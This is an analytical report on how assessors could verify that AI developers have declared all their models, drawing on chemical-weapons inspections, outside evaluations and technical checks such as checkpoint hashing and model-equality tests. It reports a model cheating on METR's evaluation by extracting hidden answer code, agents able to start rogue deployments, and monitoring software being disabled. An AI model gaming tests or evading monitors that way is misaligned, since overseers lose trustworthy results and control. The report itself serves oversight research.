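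Russia, Assad's former ally, accuses the OPCW of prolonging the case for political reasons and says it has "reasonable doubts" about findings against the old government, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). The new government does have an interest in blaming its predecessor. But Russia's objection is harder to sustain now that OPCW inspectors have counted the bombs and watched their destruction than it was when the evidence consisted of samples and implausible answers.

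The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, with 19 issues still open. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure before its rights could be restored, so members first had to create a Syria-only exception that let the council act on the progress made so far. Members therefore rewarded the government for correcting a false declaration before anyone could say the declaration was complete.

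Syria's declaration may never be complete. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect it to be fully accurate, partly because Israeli air strikes had complicated the search, as Flatoff reports. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell to keep the weapons from extremists, and the strikes may have destroyed evidence. In January, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the new government had reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Even a cooperative state can fail to account for something it has disclosed, and it can't declare what its predecessor hid if it can't find it.

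Looking for what a state left out can also be expensive. Donors have given or pledged €64.3 million for the OPCW's missions in Syria, which include investigations of attacks. They paid just over €48 million into the earlier fund for destroying the declared stockpile, though several countries also contributed ships and other help.

### Libya's second declaration

Libya renounced chemical and nuclear weapons in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, and joined the convention early the next year. It declared about 25 tonnes of sulfur mustard in bulk containers, more than 1,000 tonnes of ingredients, a disused factory and 3,563 empty aerial bombs. Bulldozers crushed the bombs within weeks as inspectors watched. Libya did not start destroying the mustard until 2010 and had destroyed about half when the equipment broke down in February 2011, just before an uprising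 against the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

Western governments had often cited Libya as a model of voluntary disarmament. In November 2011, after the uprising overthrew Gaddafi, the new authorities declared mustard-filled munitions that his government had never reported: several hundred artillery shells and a few aerial bombs. Inspectors examined them in January 2012 and confirmed they were chemical munitions. Libya finished destroying its mustard and filled munitions in early 2014, and the last ingredients for making chemical weapons left for Germany in 2016.

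The hidden shells and bombs contained only a small fraction of the mustard that Libya had declared. But the declared mustard was in containers and the declared bombs were empty, so Gaddafi had kept back the only chemical weapons that were ready to use. An inspector who measured completeness by weight would have rated Libya's declaration highly. An AI assessor could make the same mistake by counting models. A developer that declares 49 of its 50 models has declared 98% of them, even if the missing one is the model that matters most.

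### What ended the concealment

In both countries, the hidden weapons were revealed because the governments that hid them fell. Nanar Hawach of the International Crisis Group told Arab News that a change of government had achieved in Syria what a decade of red lines, sanctions and strikes had not, and that the new leaders were cooperating because they wanted sanctions relief. The new Libyan authorities also had good reason to seek Western support.

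Inspectors contributed more in Syria than in Libya. The Declaration Assessment Team knew from its first year that Syria's declaration had gaps, and its list of open questions gave later teams a starting point. But for a decade the team could not reach the weapons. Libya's declaration seems to have caused no comparable public dispute before 2011, so the new authorities' disclosure was more of a surprise.

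Like the nuclear cases, these two cannot show how often states hide weapons, but they suggest that evidence survives in documents and with former staff. Syria's new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by June 2026, and OPCW teams have interviewed former weapons experts several times. An AI program would also have files and former staff, but an assessor can't count on the government being overthrown to get access to them.

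### Challenge inspections

Any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other state has no right to refuse. This power should have helped in Syria. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can then negotiate limits on the inspection, known as managed access, to protect secrets unrelated to compliance, but it must let the team into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival.

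No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has for years formally accused several members, including Russia and Iran, of violating the convention, but has not asked for an inspection of either. There are several plausible reasons. The accuser has to name a place, which may reveal an intelligence source. The accused can retaliate with a request of its own. And if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can present the result as proof of innocence.

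The last of these reasons can deter even an accuser who is nearly certain. Suppose the accuser gains G if inspectors find proof of a violation and loses L if they find nothing. Requesting an inspection is worthwhile only if the chance of finding proof is above L ÷ (G + L), which is 50% when G and L are equal. In that case, an accuser who is 90% sure that a rival is cheating, but only 50% sure that the evidence will still be at the named site, has a 45% chance of finding proof and does better not to request an inspection.

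In Syria, governments also worked through the Security Council and special investigations, which spread the responsibility for accusing Assad. The OPCW's Executive Council ordered further inspections in 2020, but in May 2026 the organization was still waiting for safe conditions to carry them out.

The power to request a challenge inspection may deter some violations even though no state has used it, and nobody can observe the violations it prevented. But it did not deter Syria. Each year without a request also makes the first one seem a more serious accusation, and the IAEA's special inspections have had a similar history. An AI agreement that relied on one rival to accuse another would probably meet the same reluctance. The delay before inspectors enter would also be a problem, since about five days can pass after notice is given. Inspectors can watch the exits for trucks carrying bombs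 during that time, but a developer could send a model's weights over a network and delete the local copy within hours.

### The Novichok agents and the limits of a list

The convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and keeps types and quantities that fit that use. The convention's schedules are narrower lists, used to determine which chemicals governments report routinely and which plants inspectors visit, so a state can break the convention with a chemical that appears on none of them.

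Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret from the 1970s. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the program in 1992, shortly before the convention opened for signature, but the convention's schedules did not name the agents. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of other chemical weapons, and in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed them all. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, with a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement and denied having had such a program. It is not publicly known whether the poison came from an old stock or a new batch.

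In November 2019, 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure, the member states agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect. The change came into force on 7 June 2020. Less than three months later, in August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned, and the OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that closely resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list.

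The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement that required developers to declare models by name, or by a technical description such as the amount of pretraining computation. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model that did not match the description. A definition based on what a model can do would resemble the convention's purpose-based definition and would be much harder to design around. But assessors have to test a model to learn what it can do, and they can't test a model that nobody has declared. The convention deals with a similar problem by using a broad prohibition to settle what is illegal and a list to decide where inspectors go first. An AI agreement could do the same, as long as nobody treated the list as the limit of the duty to declare.

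### From "all declared" to "all"

The OPCW was careful about what it said it had verified in Syria, but others were not. Secretary of State John Kerry said on American television in July 2014 that the deal with Syria had removed 100 percent of the chemical weapons. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim mostly true but withdrew the rating in April 2017, after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. The al-bab article describes the same error on social media, where people took the verified destruction to mean that Syria no longer had any chemical weapons.

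Verified destruction of a declared stockpile is very weak evidence that no undeclared one exists, because a state that is hiding weapons has strong reason to cooperate in destroying the rest. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a state kept something back. If 95% of honest states and 90% of concealing ones destroy everything they declared, then completed destruction lowers the chance of concealment only to 39%.

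Even a carefully worded statement about declared weapons can be misread as covering all weapons. The OPCW has repeatedly stated that Syria's declaration is not accurate and complete. When the United States finished destroying its own stockpile in July 2023, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) announced the destruction of "all declared chemical weapons stockpiles" worldwide, while Syria's bombs were still hidden. The word "declared" makes the statement accurate, but it is easy to drop. An AI assessor's finding that all of a state's declared models scored below the trigger could turn into "the state has no dangerous models" just as quickly, especially if governments wanted to believe it. The qualification might be harder to leave out if the same sentence gave the number of suspected but unexamined sites, such as the 100 or more in Syria.

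The Syrian deal was a partial success even though the declaration was false, because it removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country where the militant group Islamic State soon held large areas. Air strikes could hardly have destroyed that much safely. Assad's later sarin attacks killed far fewer people than the Ghouta attack, although fear of retaliation may have contributed to this as well as the deal. Libya's partial declaration similarly put most of its mustard agent under inspection years before the civil war. If either state had had to choose between a complete declaration and none, it might well have chosen none.

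This defence of partial declarations is weaker for AI models. Destroying a tonne of declared mustard agent leaves the state with a tonne less, but testing a declared model doesn't reduce the developer's capability, and deleting it achieves little if the developer has another copy. Computing hardware is a better comparison. If a state declares 80% of its advanced chips and an agreement shuts them down or restricts their use, the state loses much of its capacity to train new models, even if it never declares the other 20%.

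## Which models outside evaluators have been given

AI companies have let outsiders test their models for several years, almost always on terms the companies could have refused. This is the best direct evidence of how AI developers behave when they can choose what an assessor sees. Most of it comes from American companies protecting their products and reputations, and no treaty would have halted a company's training if its model had scored too high. The evidence can therefore show how much choice developers have and how they have tended to use it, but not how a state would behave if a high score threatened a program it considered vital.

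### Testing models before release

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. The developer decides which model to release and when, so it also decides what the evaluator examines.

METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, each on one or a few models. It worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone could download. METR chose those models itself, but only from what their developers had published.

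Evaluators can get very good access to a model that is about to be released. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). METR still could not settle on a score because the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The test estimates how long a software task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at it half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

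METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Even an evaluator with the right model file may therefore depend on the developer's evidence. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published post. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

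Evaluators have often received an earlier version of a model than the one released to the public. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects examples from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. miclchen compiled the list with AI and only spot-checked it, but it quotes the original documents. OpenAI described its practice with the o3 model in a survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025).

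| Model and release date | Evaluator | What the evaluator received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint, for 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | Several outside assessors | Early checkpoints and the final launch candidates |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | A first checkpoint four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | An early snapshot one week before release |
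| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | One checkpoint 12 days before release, another 10 days before |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Two pre-release checkpoints, over 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | The final checkpoint and the "railfree" version |

Evaluators most likely received earlier copies because developers keep training until shortly before release, so the finished model doesn't exist when testing starts. None of this suggests that a company picked a weak copy to hide an ability, but the invented state could give the same reason as an excuse for submitting an earlier, weaker copy of lineage B. Readers would need scores for the tested and released copies on the same tasks to know whether the difference mattered in a real case.

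Giving evaluators more time can make this problem worse. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. If the developer has already fixed its release date, a test of that length has to use a copy that will be about four weeks old at release. A rule could require the developer to stop training the model during the evaluation, which would be expensive, or to allow a short retest of the final version. OpenAI did something close to the second option with o3, giving assessors both early and final versions.

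An outside evaluator given only short access to a model may also reach no verdict on it. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop. A count of the evaluators named in the system card would not show this.

Other researchers are unlikely to notice if the tested and released versions differ. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Different test settings could explain many of these disagreements, but so could different model versions, because developers and testers use model names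 loosely. Results for GPT-4 appear under at least three labels, only one of which specifies a dated version.

### Choosing a variant for a leaderboard

Developers have a motive to select the version that outsiders see when a high score is good publicity. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had tested many private variants on the site and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and denied treating developers unfairly.

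In April 2025 Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick's second place on a site that ranks models by user votes. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released. The released version came 32nd when the site ranked it. Meta had mentioned that the submitted version was experimental, but the site's operators said it should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

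These companies wanted their models to look strong, whereas a developer subject to a capability trigger would want its model to look weak. The cases are still relevant because they show developers choosing among variants when the rules allowed it and they could gain from it. Looking weak should also be easier, because a developer may already have a weak enough model among its archived early checkpoints, while Meta had to build a version that voters liked.

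A developer that publishes its intermediate versions gives up the choice of which ones outsiders can test. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS did this with their two Apertus 1.5 models (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*). They released the weights, training data and code, and a separate checkpoint for each main stage of training after pretraining. Outsiders can run the same test on each checkpoint to see at which stage an ability appears. The published base versions were saved before the models were trained to follow instructions and behave well, so testers don't have to ask the developers for a copy without that training. The developers also ran their own manual tests before release, in areas including weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking.

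The tester thus chooses which checkpoint to test, instead of the developer. But developers give up less by publishing a model that is not at the frontier, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are less capable than others. Publishing the weights of a model that could break into computer networks would defeat the purpose of most safety agreements.

### Models that stay inside the company

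Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to the risk reports that new laws require. The guide's definition of internal use also covers public models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. An evaluator who tests the public version could underestimate what employees can do with the internal version of the same name.

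The gap between public and internal models now seems large. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

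The invented state's lineage B therefore has real counterparts, though outsiders know that they exist. Employees told Mills that both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, for safety reasons. But if a company did this, an evaluator who examined only models awaiting release would never see its best one, even if the company hid nothing.

Testing at release can also come too late. Unreleased models were responsible for this year's hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This point about timing is hard to dispute, though Apollo would benefit from the deeper access it recommends.

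### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR asked companies for the strongest models they had, instead of waiting for them to be released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. It examines the risk that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment" inside a company. METR uses this term for a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

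Each company gave METR access to what METR describes as the company's most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which of their secrets it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

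METR calls the exercise entity-based, meaning that it reviews everything relevant that an organisation holds at a given date rather than testing one named model. METR designed it to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything. In its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR judges this approach much more promising for assessing misalignment, the risk that a model works against its developer's intentions, than reviewing one model when it goes public.

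An entity-based request also makes it harder to mislead an assessor without lying. If an assessor asks the invented state's developer for its latest product, the developer can submit lineage A and comply in full. But submitting A would be a false answer to a request for the developer's most capable model. Employees who know about B would know their employer had lied, and some might report it.

But the assessor still needs a way to detect a false answer. METR's executive summary describes no check that the four companies supplied their strongest models. METR did ask how each company used AI, which could have exposed a substitution because the use of a much stronger model would probably have been visible in the engineers' work. However, the answers came from the companies. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, but the purpose was to test the software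 that monitors AI agents, which the researcher managed to disable or fool with modest effort.

METR tested capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would have taken human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement and stealth. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against a company's efforts to find and shut them down.

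If a company had held back a stronger model, the first half of that conclusion would still hold, because a stronger model could presumably do at least as much, but the reassuring second half might not. Assessors depend much more on having seen the best model when they report what AI systems can't yet do than when they report what they can.

METR said openly that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The pilot's most serious limit was that any company could leave without public notice at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR does not report that any company left, but if five had started and the one with the most alarming results had withdrawn, readers would have seen the same report on four companies. The right to leave silently therefore creates the same uncertainty as in Dye's model.

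Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies. Unlike in some earlier arrangements, however, the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before it planned to publish, but only to notify them.

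The pilot got METR closer to the companies' strongest models than testing at release would have. Four American companies took part willingly, and no Chinese companies were involved. METR has since carried out a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working inside a company might notice a model that nobody had mentioned. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The two companies then interpreted the promise quite differently.

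Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"), reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов also reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

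This arrangement gives an assessor the best chance so far of finding an omission, because someone who can see what other teams are working on doesn't depend on management's list of models. It would work less well if a company kept its most sensitive projects from most employees, as a defence contractor would. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks, but those examiners have legal authority, whereas METR relies on an agreement with the company.

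Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories in its October announcement. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

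Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since competitors read these reports. But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement. Another government might be unwilling to do that, particularly if it suspected an American nonprofit of favouring American companies.

OpenAI chose narrower terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They work on alignment and safeguards, meaning whether models do what their developers intend and whether the company would notice if they didn't. None is responsible for establishing which OpenAI model is the most capable.

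Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. In terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI promises Apollo access to "selected" models and training checkpoints, some of them unreleased. Access depends on what each evaluation needs, but OpenAI grants it and so presumably makes the final selection. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers.

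METR's part of the program has a clearer rule. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample the relevant checkpoints, so OpenAI can't steer it towards a weak one. OpenAI also can't choose a smaller run without breaking the rule. To confirm that the run is the largest, METR would need to compare the computation used in all of OpenAI's runs. Even if OpenAI identifies the largest run honestly, METR might miss the most dangerous model, because a smaller run on hacking tasks could produce a model that is better at hacking.

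NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees but welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

OpenAI's rules on publication matter most if an evaluator learns something by accident. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions a strong model that Apollo can't examine. Apollo might be unable to confirm this independently, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo would then be allowed to report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would not learn about the model, but they would know that something was missing, which is more than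 they would learn if Apollo withdrew without explanation.

### The European Commission and Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, the European Commission asked to see Claude Mythos and did not get access, the clearest recent case of a public authority failing to obtain a particular model. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos had far-reaching hacking abilities. It withheld the model from the public but gave a preview to government agencies and a small group of mostly American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software.

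The Commission then tried for weeks to get access. On 11 May its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said officials had met Anthropic four or five times without success (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Anthropic also missed a hearing at the European Parliament, which had invited it at short notice.

OpenAI offered the European Commission its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Schaefer says OpenAI was already sharing the model, while LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, describes talks about access. In either case, OpenAI chose which model to offer. It presented the offer as a way to help Europe defend its institutions and infrastructure, so the Commission had no assurance that it was seeing OpenAI's strongest model.

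Outsiders can only infer Anthropic's motives. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that the company wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. Law noted that the UK AI Security Institute had a proven record, unlike the EU's AI Office. The White House also opposed wider access on security grounds, so Anthropic may not have been entirely free to grant it. OpenAI could gain goodwill in Brussels at a rival's expense. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to hide what Mythos could do, since it had announced those abilities itself.

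The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August. Article 92 lets it request access to a model to evaluate it. If the provider refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regnier had said in the spring that the Commission would use these powers to get access to Mythos if necessary. The right to request Mythos is not evidence that the Commission has received or tested it, and the extent to which the Act covers models used only by their developers is disputed.

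An American company could still face a European demand for access that its own government opposes. An international assessor would have the same problem whenever a developer's home state considered a model too sensitive to share. In May that state was the United States, which kept its allies' authority waiting for access.

The Commission also knew what to ask for only because Anthropic had announced Mythos. If Anthropic had used the model internally without announcing it, European officials would not have known to request meetings, and they would not have received the refusal they complained about.

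## Experiments on tying a submitted model to its training run

An assessor who receives a model usually has to take the developer's word that it is the model people are using and that it came from the declared training run. Researchers have tested ways to check both claims, so this evidence comes from AI rather than from analogy. Most of them were studying other problems, such as companies that sell access to one model but serve a cheaper one, and few of their experiments involved an opponent with a state's resources. Checks on whether a service runs the claimed model already work on commercial systems. The largest published experiment on checking a training run used a model with about 2 billion parameters, or weights, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more.

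*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared ones. Checking whether a model was "generated as claimed" belongs to the first task, so even a perfect check would show that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete.

### Recording checkpoints as the developer saves them

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. A developer can therefore send an assessor the hash of a checkpoint without revealing the weights. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the developer cannot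 later pass off another file as that checkpoint.

Suppose an agreement requires developers to report a hash of each checkpoint on the day they save it, and the run that produces lineage B has 200 checkpoints. The assessor then holds 200 hashes, which take up 6,400 bytes. After the run, the assessor asks for the last checkpoint and checkpoint 137, hashes the files it receives, and compares the results with the list. If the developer sends the copy of B that scores 41% instead of the final one that scores 62%, its hash will not match the one reported for the final checkpoint. Because the assessor chooses the checkpoint, the state can no longer pass by submitting its weakest one.

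The developer might say that some files no longer exist. If 20 of the 200 are missing and the assessor names 10 at random, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the 10 will be missing. Lack of storage would be a poor excuse for missing files. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the size of a checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters at about 810 gigabytes, so 200 of them would need 162 terabytes. The paper describes half that amount as modest for a frontier computing cluster.

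The developer can also pair the hashes, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and its final hash commits the developer to all 200 files. The developer can prove that a file belongs to the tree by supplying at most eight other hashes.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, suggests such a rule for an agreement between rival states. Developers would send at least one independent body commitments to every checkpoint and its training data, without revealing either. The body could later pick random records for the developer to enter into a secure facility, which would release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand. The design is a draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes.

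The 200 hashes prove that the developer had those files on those dates, but not that training produced them, since a file of random numbers has a hash too. They also do not reveal a lineage that the developer never recorded, such as B if the state reports only A's checkpoints. The dates might help a little, because a three-week gap in an otherwise regular series would need an explanation.

### Comparing the outputs of two models

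Matching a file to a hash does not show that the developer's staff or customers are using that file. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running both the evaluation and the everyday service in protected areas of the chips, which could confirm that both use the same code and weights. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a state. The alternative is to send questions to the service and compare its answers with those of the submitted model.

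A language model picks its words partly at random, so two copies of the same model will answer the same question differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole samples of answers. In their main experiments, they asked each model to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token, and then calculated

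average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If answers match in 8 positions on average within each sample but only 5 between the samples, the result is 8 + 8 − 2 × 5 = 6. Gao and colleagues decided how large a result is suspicious by repeatedly comparing the reference model with itself and setting a threshold that only 5% of those results exceeded.

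The test detected altered versions of five open models at a median rate of 77.4%. The alterations were watermarks and compression, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. When a model had been fine-tuned for a single round on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test questions came from Wikipedia. When one model replaced another, the test detected every swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three quarters.

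Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven did not match the weights that Meta had published. The researchers used a stricter 1% threshold, so chance alone would explain fewer than one of these mismatches. The services may have compressed the models or set them up incorrectly, so a mismatch is not proof of deception. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

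Later work found the method less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that in most cases the method detected compressed versions of smaller models only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. Honest providers running the same model could also look quite different from each other because they used different software.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, took one answer to each question from the service and ranked it among many from a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the trusted copy typically supplies 100 answers and that, if the two models are the same, the service's answer should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Zhu and colleagues found their test more powerful than earlier ones for the same number of questions.

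Both tests did badly once auditors had to allow for differences between honest providers. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) set thresholds to tolerate a range of legitimate settings, then used a substitute model to answer 10% of 200 requests. Adapted versions of both older tests caught none of these substitutions in the main comparison.

TokenRhythm's own test measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, such as a different randomness setting, and counts the answers that still look odd. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services, and the test detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

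The test did worst when a model was replaced with its previous release, which was the same size and came from the developer's own platform. Under ordinary user settings, it never caught the substitution when 10% of requests were switched, and caught it 7% of the time when 25% were. A developer who wanted to mislead a capability assessor would probably submit a similarly close relative of the model in use. However, that developer would replace the model entirely, and TokenRhythm tested no share above 25%.

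*KBF* (2026) reports the best error rates. Its test, which uses questions at the limits of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions across 16 commercial services from eight model families. It raised no false alarms in 16 controls, though 16 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. The substitutions would each save a dishonest reseller money, so the models probably differed more than two checkpoints of one lineage would.

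Anyone can run these tests on a public assistant. To test an internal model, the assessor would need access to the tools that the developer's engineers use. The METR team at Anthropic reportedly has this access. A match would show that those tools run the submitted model, but the engineers might have another tool that runs a stronger one.

### Repeating parts of a training run

To show that a model came from a particular run, a developer can keep a training transcript, which records the code, the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and the checkpoints. A verifier who starts from checkpoint 136 and trains on the recorded data should arrive at checkpoint 137. Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier repeats a random sample.

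Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. Later researchers found that dishonest trainers can sometimes produce records that pass such checks with less computation than honest training requires. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit nevertheless proposed partial re-execution to check compliance with rules on large training runs. The verifier would repeat parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted.

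The same year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud published a statistical check that needs less computation. A model tends to do unusually well on data it has just been trained on, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect on the data that the transcript places immediately before it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that the check resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning but depends on a memorization effect that may not always occur. The check is also poor at detecting data left out of the transcript. A model could show the effect for everything in its transcript and still have had an undeclared round of training on hacking tasks.

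Re-execution is difficult in practice because an honest repeat rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different chips add in different orders. These tiny differences grow over thousands of training steps. A verifier who allows for them may also miss small acts of cheating.

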